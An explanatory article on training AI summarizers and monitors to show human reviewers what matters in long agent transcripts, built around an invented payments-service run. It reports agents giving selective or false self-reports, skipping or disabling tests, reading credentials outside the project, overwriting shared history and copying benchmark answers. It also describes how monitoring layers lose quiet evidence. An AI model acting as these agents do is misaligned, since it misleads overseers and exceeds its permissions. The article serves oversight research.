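# Training AI models to show human reviewers what matters in agent transcripts

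## Agent transcripts and the people who review them

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with a set of tools, that works towards a goal over many steps with little human input. An agent fixing a bug opens files, edits them, runs commands, gets error messages and tries again, for minutes or days. The software around the model records these steps in order in an agent transcript. People use transcripts to decide whether to accept an agent's work, whether to believe a test result, or whether an agent did something it should not have done. Few people read a long transcript in full, so other AI models shorten transcripts and point to the parts a person should see. The person's decision then depends heavily on which parts those models pick.

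### What a transcript holds

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, distinguish an agent from a chatbot by saying that an agent runs in a loop and works out for itself how to do the task, using tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop, passes messages between the model and the tools, and controls what information the model receives.

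The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has described the loop for its own test agents. The model receives one message describing its role and another describing its task. Its reply can include hidden reasoning, a plain-text comment, and a tool call, which is a request to run a command or open a file. The scaffold carries out the call and returns the output, and the model replies again, until the attempt ends. A transcript is the whole exchange, including the instructions.

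The agent's instructions matter because they determine whether an action, such as opening a certain file, was a violation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these instructions can come from the test, the scaffold and the company that supplies the model all at once, so it can take some work to establish exactly what the agent saw.

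Transcripts often lack the agent's reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found reasoning in only 11.5% of the 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from real developers, and it was mostly in fragments of about 40 characters. Tool calls are more dependable because the scaffold records them as they happen, and the agent can't choose how the record is worded. The agent writes its own self-report, an account of its work usually given in its final message, and reviewers can check it against the tool calls.

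### Who reads them

Many reviewers are developers who have given a coding agent a task and returned to a message saying it is done. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They skimmed its summaries afterwards and tended to take passing tests as proof that the code was right. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, where skimming is safer than it would be after a run of several hours.

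A later survey of 203 developers, by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, suggests that the attention goes to the code and much less to how the agent produced it. More than half of the respondents inspected the changed lines, but only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. Yet a command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without leaving any mark on the code. (The sample was not representative, so the percentages describe these respondents and perhaps not developers at large.)

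Evaluators run agents on test tasks and read the transcripts to check whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the center used AI-assisted review to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests.

Safety staff review a transcript when a monitor, a model that scores transcripts for whether a person should look at them, raises an alert. The trade outlet IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. These readers often need to see more than a single suspicious line. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that every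 step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something no one would have approved. The monitor it describes reviews the run as it happens and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

### Why full reading fails

In a single case study, the UK AI Security Institute ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, and many were longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, 10,000 words take 40 minutes to read. If every transcript were that long, one person would need about two working years to read them all.

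Transcripts can be long, and reviewers may also have to follow several that were produced at the same time, because some agents start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the job. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers rated keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner from an earlier study who said that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

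Users may also lack the expertise to judge an agent's work, however long they look at it. For example, an agent can work competently in a programming language that its user has never learned. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model."

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample of transcripts, some in full and others only at the start and end. This suits an evaluator who wants to know how common a fault is, but it does little for a developer with one transcript and one decision to make, or for a safety team looking for a handful of bad sessions among millions.

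### Why a final score is not enough

Kirgis and colleagues make the fullest case against skipping the transcript and looking only at the outcome, such as whether the tests passed or the agent completed the task. Reviewers might prefer this shortcut because reading takes so much effort. The argument is about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, but much of it also applies to ordinary work.

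An agent's score can be higher or lower than its ability warrants. Web-browsing agents have raised their scores by finding a benchmark's answers in a public repository and copying them. Missing tools and faulty grading lower scores. The UK AI Security Institute found that one model did almost nothing in about 30% of its attempts except apologise and decline, hundreds of times over. These refusals were counted as failures of skill, which lowered the model's pass rate.

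Even an accurate score may be a poor measure of how useful the agent will be. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by the evaluation group METR, in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the agent-written fixes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. A score also doesn't show harm done along the way, so an agent that fails through a minor syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project's code.

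Their example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays a customer service representative and a second model plays the customer. Reading the transcripts, they found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. An agent's score is the share of tasks it gets right in all five attempts, and removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was expected because they began looking for faults in tasks that nearly every agent failed. But a team at Amazon had checked the benchmark separately and listed 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which were the same. The transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to let a pushy customer talk it into breaking the rules, although the two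 scored about equally.

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that better benchmarks would solve the problem, but doubt it in practice because no designer foresees every shortcut. Judging an agent only by its results may be right for a throwaway prototype, but it is a poor rule for an agent with access to customer data, which may take actions that cannot be undone. A stronger objection to transcript review is that at this scale the readers will themselves be AI models, which make mistakes of their own.

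### Summaries and flags

Such a model can give a reviewer summaries and flags. A summary is a shorter account of what happened, written by a model called a summarizer, and it helps a reviewer who has already decided to look at a transcript. A flag is a judgment that a transcript, or some point in it, needs a person's attention, so it helps reviewers decide where to look. Flags can come from a monitor or from a scanner, which is a function that looks for one kind of event.

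Four terms describe how well flagging works:

- Recall is the share of the real problems that the monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that turn out to be real problems.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags anyway.
- The base rate is how common real problems are among all transcripts.

Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 look for faulty tasks in the airline benchmark and compared its answers with their own manual check. The model flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, including 23 of the 25 faulty ones, for a recall of 92% and a precision of 66%. It also flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, a false-positive rate of 48%. Its output is useful as a first pass before a human check, which partly answers the third objection.

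It would be useless on OpenAI's internal traffic. Half the airline tasks were faulty, but fewer than one in ten thousand sessions at OpenAI raised a moderate alert, and many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. At a base rate of one in ten thousand, even a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real problem.

### An invented example

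In this invented example, a company asks a coding agent to repair its payments service and run the integration test, which checks that the service works with the systems around it. The agent takes 600 actions, and six things about the run stand out.

| | Event | Trace in the transcript | Trace in the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads a credential file outside the project | One file read | None |
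| B | Marks a failing test as skipped | One edit | One changed line |
| C | Overwrites the team's shared version history | One command | None |
| D | Never runs the integration test | An instruction with no matching action | None |
| E | Spends 40 minutes on a software dependency, an outside library that the service relies on | Several hundred actions | A new version number |
| F | The remaining tests pass | Test output near the end | None |

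The agent's self-report reads: "I spent about 40 minutes resolving a version conflict in one of the payments service's dependencies. The remaining tests pass."

Both sentences are true, but a developer who reads them will probably conclude that the service works and put it back into use. One test would still fail if it ran, no one has tried the service with neighbouring services, colleagues may have lost work, and someone should probably replace the credentials. The only hint is the word "remaining", which a busy reader will pass over. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the problem. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, uses a better standard: whether a user who read only the agent's prose would be misled when the agent's own records contained the correct information. The study also describes similar real cases,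 including agents that reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them.

The self-report could have failed more simply, by making a false statement, such as that the integration test had passed. One search of the transcript would have exposed it. Such claims are common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Transluce found overselling in 1.8% of sessions in the same collection, but counted only severe cases, in which the misstatement was flagrant or had serious consequences. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, has examples of builders vouching for code that had never run in its final form.

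The invented report instead leaves events out. *AgentSWE* describes a real case in which an agent's final report omitted four regressions, things its changes had made worse, that the agent had noted in its own records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that self-reports mention about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, since no one wants to hear about every file an agent opened. The invented report is at fault because of which events it omits.

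A summarizer could mention all six events and still fail the reader. Suppose it wrote three paragraphs on the dependency, reported that the remaining tests pass, and ended with a line saying the agent had also consulted a configuration file, adjusted a test, tidied the version history and left the integration test for later. That account is arguably true and leaves nothing out, but it gives the serious events as little space as trivial ones. A queue of flags fails in the same way when accurate alerts about trivial events bury the one that matters. Summarizers can easily make this mistake because serious events tend to be brief. Only 0.3% of the actions in SWE-chat matched a pattern for irreversible commands, which would be about two in a run of 600. If a summary gave each event space in proportion to the number of actions behind it, the overwritten history would get one six-hundredth of the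 page, and the integration test that never ran would get none.

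## Defining and labelling what is important to a reviewer

The number of actions behind an event is a poor guide to how much space a summary should give it, so a summarizer needs another measure. Importance labels can provide one by recording people's judgements of how much a reviewer needs to know about each event. Annotators must first agree on what "important" means. There are three reasonable definitions: an event is important if reviewers say it is, if it matches a category on a written list, or if knowing about it would change the reviewer's decision.

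### Asking reviewers

Asking reviewers is the obvious way to find out what they need, because they may know things that someone writing a general list would not. A developer may know, for example, that the payments service goes live tomorrow or that a particular test protects the largest customer.

Reviewers disagree about what is important. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts to rate how important various questions were in documents from their own fields, such as which treatment a clinical trial had tested. They measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 means that two people ranked the questions identically and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. The average was 0.60 for meeting transcripts and 0.46 for clinical trial abstracts, but only 0.16 for discussion sections of astrophysics papers. Trienes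 and colleagues suggest that people agreed more on meetings and trials because there are conventions about what summaries of them should contain. Agent transcripts are too new to have many such conventions, so agreement on them may well be low.

Reviewers also tend to ask about what they already check. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed were far more likely to inspect changed code than to audit what the agent had done. If asked in advance what a summary of the payments run should cover, a developer with those habits would probably name the code changes and the test results. The summary would then include the skipped test (B), the passing tests (F) and perhaps the integration test that never ran (D). It would omit the credential file (A) and the overwritten history (C), which left no trace in the code.

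### Working from a list

A written list deals with that gap. Someone who has thought about credentials adds "reads a credential file outside the project" once, and every annotator then looks for it. A scanner can look for many of the same things automatically. On the payments run, a list with entries for credential access, disabled tests and destructive commands would catch A, B and C. To catch D, the list would also need an entry for instructions the agent never carried out, which is easier to forget because most entries describe actions.

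A list covers only the categories that somebody thought of beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues doubted that benchmark designers could foresee every shortcut, and people writing a list face the same problem. A list can also group together actions of very different severity. Reading the password to a throwaway test database and reading the one to the live payments system both match the entry on credentials, and a reviewer who gets the same flag for both will soon stop looking at the flags. The people writing the list could add severity levels, but they would then need some basis for deciding what is severe.

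### Asking what would change the decision

The third definition provides that basis. An event is important to the extent that a reviewer who knows about it will make a less costly decision:

importance = chance that knowing changes the decision × cost avoided if it does

Decision theorists call this kind of quantity the value of information. To apply it to the payments run, suppose the developer has read only the agent's self-report and is about to put the service back into use. The figures are invented, like the rest of the example, and losses are measured in hours of staff time.

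| | Event | Chance of changing the decision | Cost avoided | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads a credential file outside the project | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| B | Marks a failing test as skipped | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| C | Overwrites the team's shared version history | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| D | Never runs the integration test | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| E | Spends 40 minutes on a software dependency | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |
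| F | The remaining tests pass | 0 | – | 0 |
| | Total | | | 27.1 |

The credential file ranks first, although it accounts for one action in 600. The overwritten history could do just as much harm, but the developer may assume that a colleague has a copy and do nothing, so reporting it achieves less. Reporting the missing integration test would almost certainly prompt the developer to run it, but the failure this would prevent is fairly minor. Reporting the dependency has almost no value, even though it took up most of the run. Reporting the passing tests has none, because the developer already planned to release the service.

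These values depend on who the reader is and when they are reading. A developer who was about to reject the agent's work might change their mind after learning that the remaining tests pass, so the value of F would no longer be zero. A security engineer who replaces credentials after any unexplained access would act on A every time, which doubles its value to 20.

This definition has weaknesses. Few annotators can tell a chance of 0.2 from 0.3, and for a rare disaster the answer depends almost entirely on two guesses, a tiny probability and an enormous loss. Learning about an event can also lead a reviewer to a worse decision, such as throwing away sound work after a false alarm, so the definition has to count the net loss avoided. "The decision" also has to include decisions about the agent as well as its work. One unexplained file read might change nothing, but the tenth might persuade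 a company to restrict the agent's access. This is still the best of the three definitions, because it gives a reason for ranking one event above another. Reviewers' opinions and written lists are then useful as evidence about what would change a decision.

### Why the values do not add up

The total of 27.1 assumes that each event has a separate effect, which is rarely true. A developer who learns about the skipped test will probably run every test before release, including the integration test. The 10 hours saved by knowing about B would then include the 5 hours saved by knowing about D. Learning about D would help only in the one case in ten where learning about B made no difference, and would add 0.1 × 0.8 × 5, or 0.4. Together the two events are worth 9.4 instead of 13, which reduces the total to 23.5.

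Events can also matter more in combination. An update to an outside library is of little interest by itself, but it gives the developer much more reason to worry if no one has tested the service with its neighbouring systems since.

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) measured a case of overlap in *CAVEAT*, which tested shopping agents in simulated online marketplaces. The marketplaces could promote certain products in eight ways, such as sponsored slots and prices that rose late in the purchase. With all eight switched off, one agent bought the best product in all 60 attempts. When the researchers switched on one at a time, the drops in that success rate added up to 105 percentage points, more than the maximum possible drop of 100. With all eight on at once, the rate dropped by 48.3 points. The techniques largely exploited the same weaknesses, just as B and D largely prompt the same decision.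 Importance values can still serve as rough weights for scoring a summary or rewarding a summarizer in training, as long as nobody treats their sum as the hours actually saved.

### Counting what people include

The pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004 in research on summarizing news, weights facts without asking anyone to define importance. Several people each summarize the same material. Annotators break the summaries into single facts and match those that mean the same thing in different words. The weight of a fact is the number of people who included it. The few facts that nearly everyone includes form the top of the pyramid, and the many that only one person includes form the base. To score a new summary, the annotators add up the weights of its facts and divide by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of facts.

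The method makes use of disagreement between summarizers by giving a middling weight to a fact that half of them include. It suits material whose readers have similar needs, such as a news story. Reviewers of an agent often differ in expertise, and the method can then go badly wrong.

Suppose four developers and a security engineer each summarize the payments run. All five say that the remaining tests pass, four mention the dependency, three mention the skipped test, and only the security engineer mentions the credential file. A two-fact summary covering the passing tests and the dependency would get a perfect score, because no other pair of facts has a higher combined weight. That pair is worth 0.1 by the decision-based values, while the credential file and the skipped test are together worth 19. A fact can have a weight of one because it is trivial or because only one person knew enough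 to see why it mattered, and the count doesn't show which. Recording who included each fact would let a trainer give extra weight to a security engineer's view of a security event.

### How people have labelled transcripts

Researchers have mostly labelled agent transcripts for something narrower than importance. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs in which agents planned trips, used websites, repaired software and did similar work. Annotators marked the root cause of each failure, defined as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error still unrepaired at the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly room price for the price of two nights. A later check corrected an error in the food and activity budget, but not the room price. The median root cause came 48 steps before the end of the run, and 28.4% came more than 100 steps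 before it, so a reviewer who reads backwards from the failure may have to read many steps to find the cause.

Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labelled the runs. For each run, they read the task, the complete transcript and the result of the automatic grading, then marked a step and wrote a reason. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of 310 comparisons, were within five steps of each other in 50.3%, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, including those that stayed ambiguous.

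Those figures are low for annotators who had a precise definition, a practice round and a question with only one right answer. The students did better, at 66.1%, on the coarser question of which role in the agent's workflow was responsible. This is some reason to ask annotators for broad levels of importance rather than exact scores.

Zhang and colleagues list other benchmarks that label the point at which failure became inevitable or the first visible sign of trouble. A reviewer who could still stop the run would want the first visible sign, while a developer trying to fix the agent would want the root cause. Neither label would cover the credential file in the payments run, since reading it caused no failure. Another limitation is that the students used model-written summaries to find their way around the transcripts. They had to base each label on the original text, but they may have been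 less likely to read passages that the summary made sound routine.

An omission is harder to label because the transcript has no step to mark. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies "unfulfilled obligations", which are actions that safety required but the agent did not take. In one real run, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program and stopped once the tests passed. None of its actions were forbidden, but it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would still work.

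Agents may often fail to do what they were required to do. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol label coding runs that had passed their functional tests. For one agent model, it labelled 56.92% of runs as having unfulfilled obligations and 30.00% as having forbidden actions. A list of only forbidden actions would miss many of these problems.

Their test set, ObligationBench, contains 240 transcripts. Half have at least one unfulfilled obligation and half have none, with 339 unfulfilled obligations in total. Each transcript's label is a list of what the agent had left undone when it stopped. GPT-5.6-Sol first picked likely candidates from 5,684 transcripts and drafted the lists. Two software engineers with more than five years' experience then corrected the drafts independently, and their complete lists matched in 82.2% of cases before they discussed the differences.

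That looks far better than the students' 40.3%, but the engineers had an easier job, because both started from the same draft and half of the drafts were empty lists, which are easy to agree on. The first filter is a bigger worry, because if GPT-5.6-Sol overlooked a kind of obligation there, the engineers may never have seen an example of it. Even against these labels, the best of 14 existing models found only 48.97% of the obligations, and a model that Feng and colleagues trained for the purpose found 57.52%. The missing integration test in the payments run should be easier to catch, since the user had asked for it in writing, whereas no one had told the other agent to make logins expire.

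Both teams decided what to look for before the labelling began. Li and colleagues started from the transcripts. One researcher read some of 200 randomly chosen shopping runs with no scheme in mind and noted where the agent departed from the user's request. These notes became a codebook, a fixed set of questions to answer about every transcript, such as whether the agent had added a priority that the user never stated, why it stopped searching, and whether it misread or forgot an important fact. The researcher applied the codebook to all 200 runs, and a second researcher checked the answers. This approach can find problems that no one would have thought to list in advance. The evidence that the labels are reliable is weaker, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the two researchers agreed, and someone who checks another person's answers is likely to accept most of them.

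They made up for this by drawing hunches from the codebook and testing each one by experiment. To find out whether prominence alone could sway an agent, they moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. The agent then bought it in 48 of 60 runs, up from 0. The same design would work with human reviewers. If some reviewers read an account that mentions an event and others read one that doesn't, the difference in their decisions estimates the first number in the importance formula, which annotators otherwise have to guess.

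### Whether models share human judgements

This labelling would matter less if models already ranked information as people do. To test whether they do, Trienes and colleagues had 13 models summarize the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. A good summarizer should drop the least important facts first as the limit shrinks, so the facts that remain in the shorter summaries show which ones the model ranks highest.

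The rankings were almost identical from one run to the next, with a correlation of 0.98, but their correlation with the experts' ratings averaged only 0.24, barely above the 0.22 of a baseline that chose text at random. The models did somewhat better when asked to rate the questions directly, averaging 0.32, with the best, GPT-4o, at 0.53. But these ratings predicted the models' own summaries poorly. Physicians, for example, gave a trial's significant statistical results the top score of 5. A model rated them 4 when asked, but in its summaries gave them the priority of a question rated 2.5. A developer therefore can't learn what a summarizer will omit by asking it what matters.

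Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer ones on judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The test involves no agent transcripts, so it is relevant to transcript review only by analogy, as both involve judging importance without an answer key. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. The researchers' own accuracy was an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing.

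One fault Baig and colleagues found was that the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the question was removed, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A summarizer could have the same fault and favour events that bear on the assigned task, such as the dependency, over side events such as the credential file.

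Outcomes are another possible standard, besides agreement with experts. Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have measured research judgement against how experiments turned out. Labels for transcripts could likewise draw on consequences, when these are known, such as whether the skipped test pointed to a fault that customers later hit.

### Before and after reading everything

A reviewer's idea of what matters also depends on how much they have read. After reading the self-report, the developer in the payments example might ask which tests passed, but after reading all 600 actions, they would ask why the agent had opened a credential file. The later question is usually the better guide for a summarizer because the developer knows more by then. However, it takes much longer to collect because someone has to read the whole transcript.

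Baig and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on how judgements change after a closer look. Their ten researchers scored proposals alone, spending about six minutes on each, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four minutes per proposal and revised their scores. A researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues outside the pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, and ten minutes per proposal is certainly far too little to read everything.

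Recordings of the discussions show that more reading could have resolved the disagreement in about a third of cases: in 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More reading wouldn't have resolved the 23% of cases where the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, or the 21% where they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. If transcript reviewers are similar, two people who had read everything would still sometimes want different summaries, so a label should record whose judgement it is.

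Judgements made after a full reading are distorted in other ways. The students who labelled failed runs knew the runs had failed, and an early mistake looks more obvious to someone who knows the outcome. An annotator may also overrate an event because it took hours to find.

A summarizer that guesses what a reviewer would want could also misjudge the reviewer's priorities and hide what they had asked about. The shopping agents in *CAVEAT* often restated a user's wishes correctly and then ranked them in a way the user never had. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave an agent two preferences of equal weight and varied only their order. In 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other, the agent bought the product that was best on the first preference mentioned, out of those it had inspected.

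A summary would be safer if it answered the reviewer's question first and then separately added what the reviewer would have asked about after reading the whole transcript. Annotators could label both parts by listing what they want to know after reading the self-report, and again after reading the full transcript. The summarizer has to learn to mention, without being asked, anything that appears only on the second list. For this developer, that would probably include the credential file and the overwritten history.

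## How a long transcript is condensed

A summarizer can report the credential file only if the line recording it is in the text the summarizer reads. With a long transcript, that line may be left out, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a run lasting days can exceed that limit many times over. Developers get around this in several ways, each of which loses different information. They summarize in stages, keep a running summary, extract particular events, let a reviewer ask questions, or compress the transcript into numbers that only another model can use.

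### Summaries of summaries

In hierarchical summarization, software splits the transcript into pieces and a model summarizes each one. A model then summarizes those summaries, and a very long transcript may need more rounds of summarizing.

Anthropic built such a system for a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets its Claude models operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains how it works. The first layer summarizes one interaction, meaning a prompt and the model's reply. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word), and its summary is a few hundred tokens long. Each summary follows a fixed format that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of these summaries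 fit into one context window. The second layer usually takes all of one user's summaries and reports the kinds of activity, the possible harms and their severity, citing typical interactions that a person can open.

The second layer can reveal harms that no single interaction shows. Clicking a button on a website may be ordinary testing, but the same click repeated across hundreds of interactions may be advertising fraud. The system's instructions list harms and also tell the model to flag other obviously harmful use. The model flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which the list didn't cover, so a written list need not limit a summarizer as strictly as it limits a simple scanner.

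Anthropic staff compared first-layer summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for judging harm, allowing for minor deficiencies. The second layer was harder to check because it draws broader conclusions. Staff read the user-level report first and, if they agreed that it pointed to misuse, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This method is good for catching false alarms but poor for catching omissions. If a report left out the evidence of misuse, staff would see no sign of a problem and wouldn't open the interactions behind it.

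*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall. The ordinary monitor judged an agent's steps one at a time and flagged the run if any step looked malicious. It caught 77% of the malicious tasks on average. Hierarchical summarization improved detection by up to 13%, and the gain was larger when a newer model did the monitoring.

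That result is weak evidence about long transcripts, because the agents could take at most 15 steps and most runs ended within ten, which left hardly anything to condense. The improvement probably came from judging each run as a whole. Tian and colleagues also measured detection only on malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic has since used hierarchical summaries to watch its own agents, according to the company's August 2026 description, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Monitors first score records of internal use. A second stage filters out common false alarms and uses a hierarchical summarization tool to pick out the most concerning actions for researchers, who read about 50 transcripts a week. By thezvi's reading of the published figures, the second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two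 cases it also discards most of the real problems. Those figures cover the filter and the summaries together, so the summaries may not have caused the losses.

### What survives several layers

Any layer can drop an important event. If each of three layers independently keeps an event 90% of the time, the event survives all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). More than a quarter of the important events would never reach the reviewer, even though each layer looks good when tested alone.

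In practice the layers are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each layer, tested separately on the same 100 events, keeps 90. Together, the three layers keep 90 if they all drop the same ten events, and 70 if each drops a different ten. Layers that use the same model and similar instructions will tend to make the same mistakes, which moves the total towards 90 but concentrates the losses on the same kind of event. In the invented figures below, a fifth of the important events are quiet ones, such as a single file read.

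| Events | Share of all events | Kept by one layer | Left after three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 80% | 99% | 97% |
| Quiet | 20% | 54% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 81% |

Overall survival is better than the 73% that independence predicts, yet about five in six of the quiet events are gone.

Another problem with testing layers separately is that each layer changes what the next one reads. If the first summary calls the credential file "a configuration file", the second layer may drop it, even if it would have kept the original line. The real survival rate could therefore be lower than any of these figures.

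Signs of a problem are less likely to survive summarization when they are spread over many steps than when they appear in a single striking event. Suppose a reviewer would recognize a problem only after seeing five particular steps together. Even if each step has a 90% chance of surviving each layer of summarization, all five survive three independent layers only 21% of the time. Each step's chance is probably below 90%, because it looks routine by itself. Repeated steps are an exception, because a summarizer can drop most of the clicks in an advertising fraud and still leave enough to show the pattern, whereas a chain of different steps may make no sense with one missing.

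*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the difficult cases into three groups. Sparse evidence is a few suspicious steps among many harmless ones. Delayed evidence is an early step whose significance becomes clear only much later. Compositional evidence is a set of steps that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Splitting a transcript makes delayed and compositional evidence especially hard to detect, because the model summarizing one piece can't see the others.

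The problem is worse for things the agent failed to do. In the payments run, the instruction to run the integration test is in the first piece, and the only evidence that the agent ignored it is that no later piece contains the test. A model that reads only the seventh piece has no reason to mention the missing test. One remedy is to give every layer the user's original instructions and have each summary list the ones the agent carried out, so that the top layer can identify any that no summary lists. Whether this works for a given summarizer has to be tested with planted events.

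### A running summary

A monitor meant to stop bad actions has to work while the agent is still running. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeAction, a system that checks each action before the agent carries it out and therefore needs an up-to-date history.

After every action, a summarizer receives the action and the screenshots from before and after it, and writes a short description of what the agent did and what visibly changed. These descriptions accumulate and replace the old screenshots. When the agent proposes its next action, the monitor reads the user's request, the descriptions, the current screenshot and the proposed action. A quick check approves actions that plainly belong to the task. The rest go through a slower analysis, which looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, and compares that with what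 the user wanted.

A description averages 41 tokens, while a screenshot takes more than 1,000. Ning and colleagues compared three kinds of history: actions alone, actions with screenshots, and actions with descriptions. Descriptions gave the best detection, and the monitor took 11 seconds per step with them, compared with 18 with screenshots. So condensing a history can improve a model's judgement as well as save money. Ning and colleagues suggest that long series of screenshots and low-level actions are hard for current models to interpret.

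With the best underlying model, DeAction caught 76.8% of the actions that departed from the user's wishes, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. Precision would be lower in ordinary use, where such actions are rarer than the 44% in the test set. The test set also has only about four labelled actions per run, compared with the 600 actions in the payments example.

The main weakness of a running summary is that it is written before anyone knows what will matter. It might describe a credential file as just another file the agent opened. If the agent sends data to an outside address 300 actions later, the monitor may need the file's name, and the summary may not include it.

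The summary also grows with every action. At 41 tokens per action, the summary of a 600-action transcript would be 24,600 tokens long and take a person more than an hour to read. That length is fine for a monitor, but a human reviewer would need a shorter summary of it. Some systems instead keep a memory of fixed size and rewrite it after each step, removing old material to make room for new.

### Scanners and timelines

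Scanners extract particular events from a transcript and leave out the rest. A scanner takes a chosen part of each transcript, such as the tool calls, and returns a result such as a yes or no. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with Meridian Labs, can run scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples that look for refusals, signs that a model has realized it is being tested, and attempts to use tools that aren't available. The recommended procedure is to narrow a broad question to signals that a scanner could locate, then check a sample of the scanner's results against known correct answers.

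Scanners miss anything nobody thought to look for, while even a weak summary might mention it in passing. The reviewer also still has to work out how the scanners' hits fit together.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, address the second problem with software that places scanner results on a shared timeline. It works in five stages:

1. Ingest: the software reads the transcript and numbers each output from the main agent as a turn.
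2. Select: the analyst chooses which attempts at the task to examine.
3. Scan: the scanners run.
4. Store: the results go into tables that the analyst can reuse or compare across runs.
5. Render: the software draws a report in which the reviewer can follow any result back to its source in the transcript.

The analyst also writes a reusable file for each family of tests, giving the task's background and defining the activities the scanners should label.

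The case study is a single run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning research paper. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in sub-agents' work. The timeline begins with a long setup of tools and permissions, during which the human operator often had to step in. The agent then alternated between building tests and running them, and finished with a long period of writing and reviewing its own paper. Writing and self-review used about three-quarters of the tokens, while coming up with solutions used only about 22,000.

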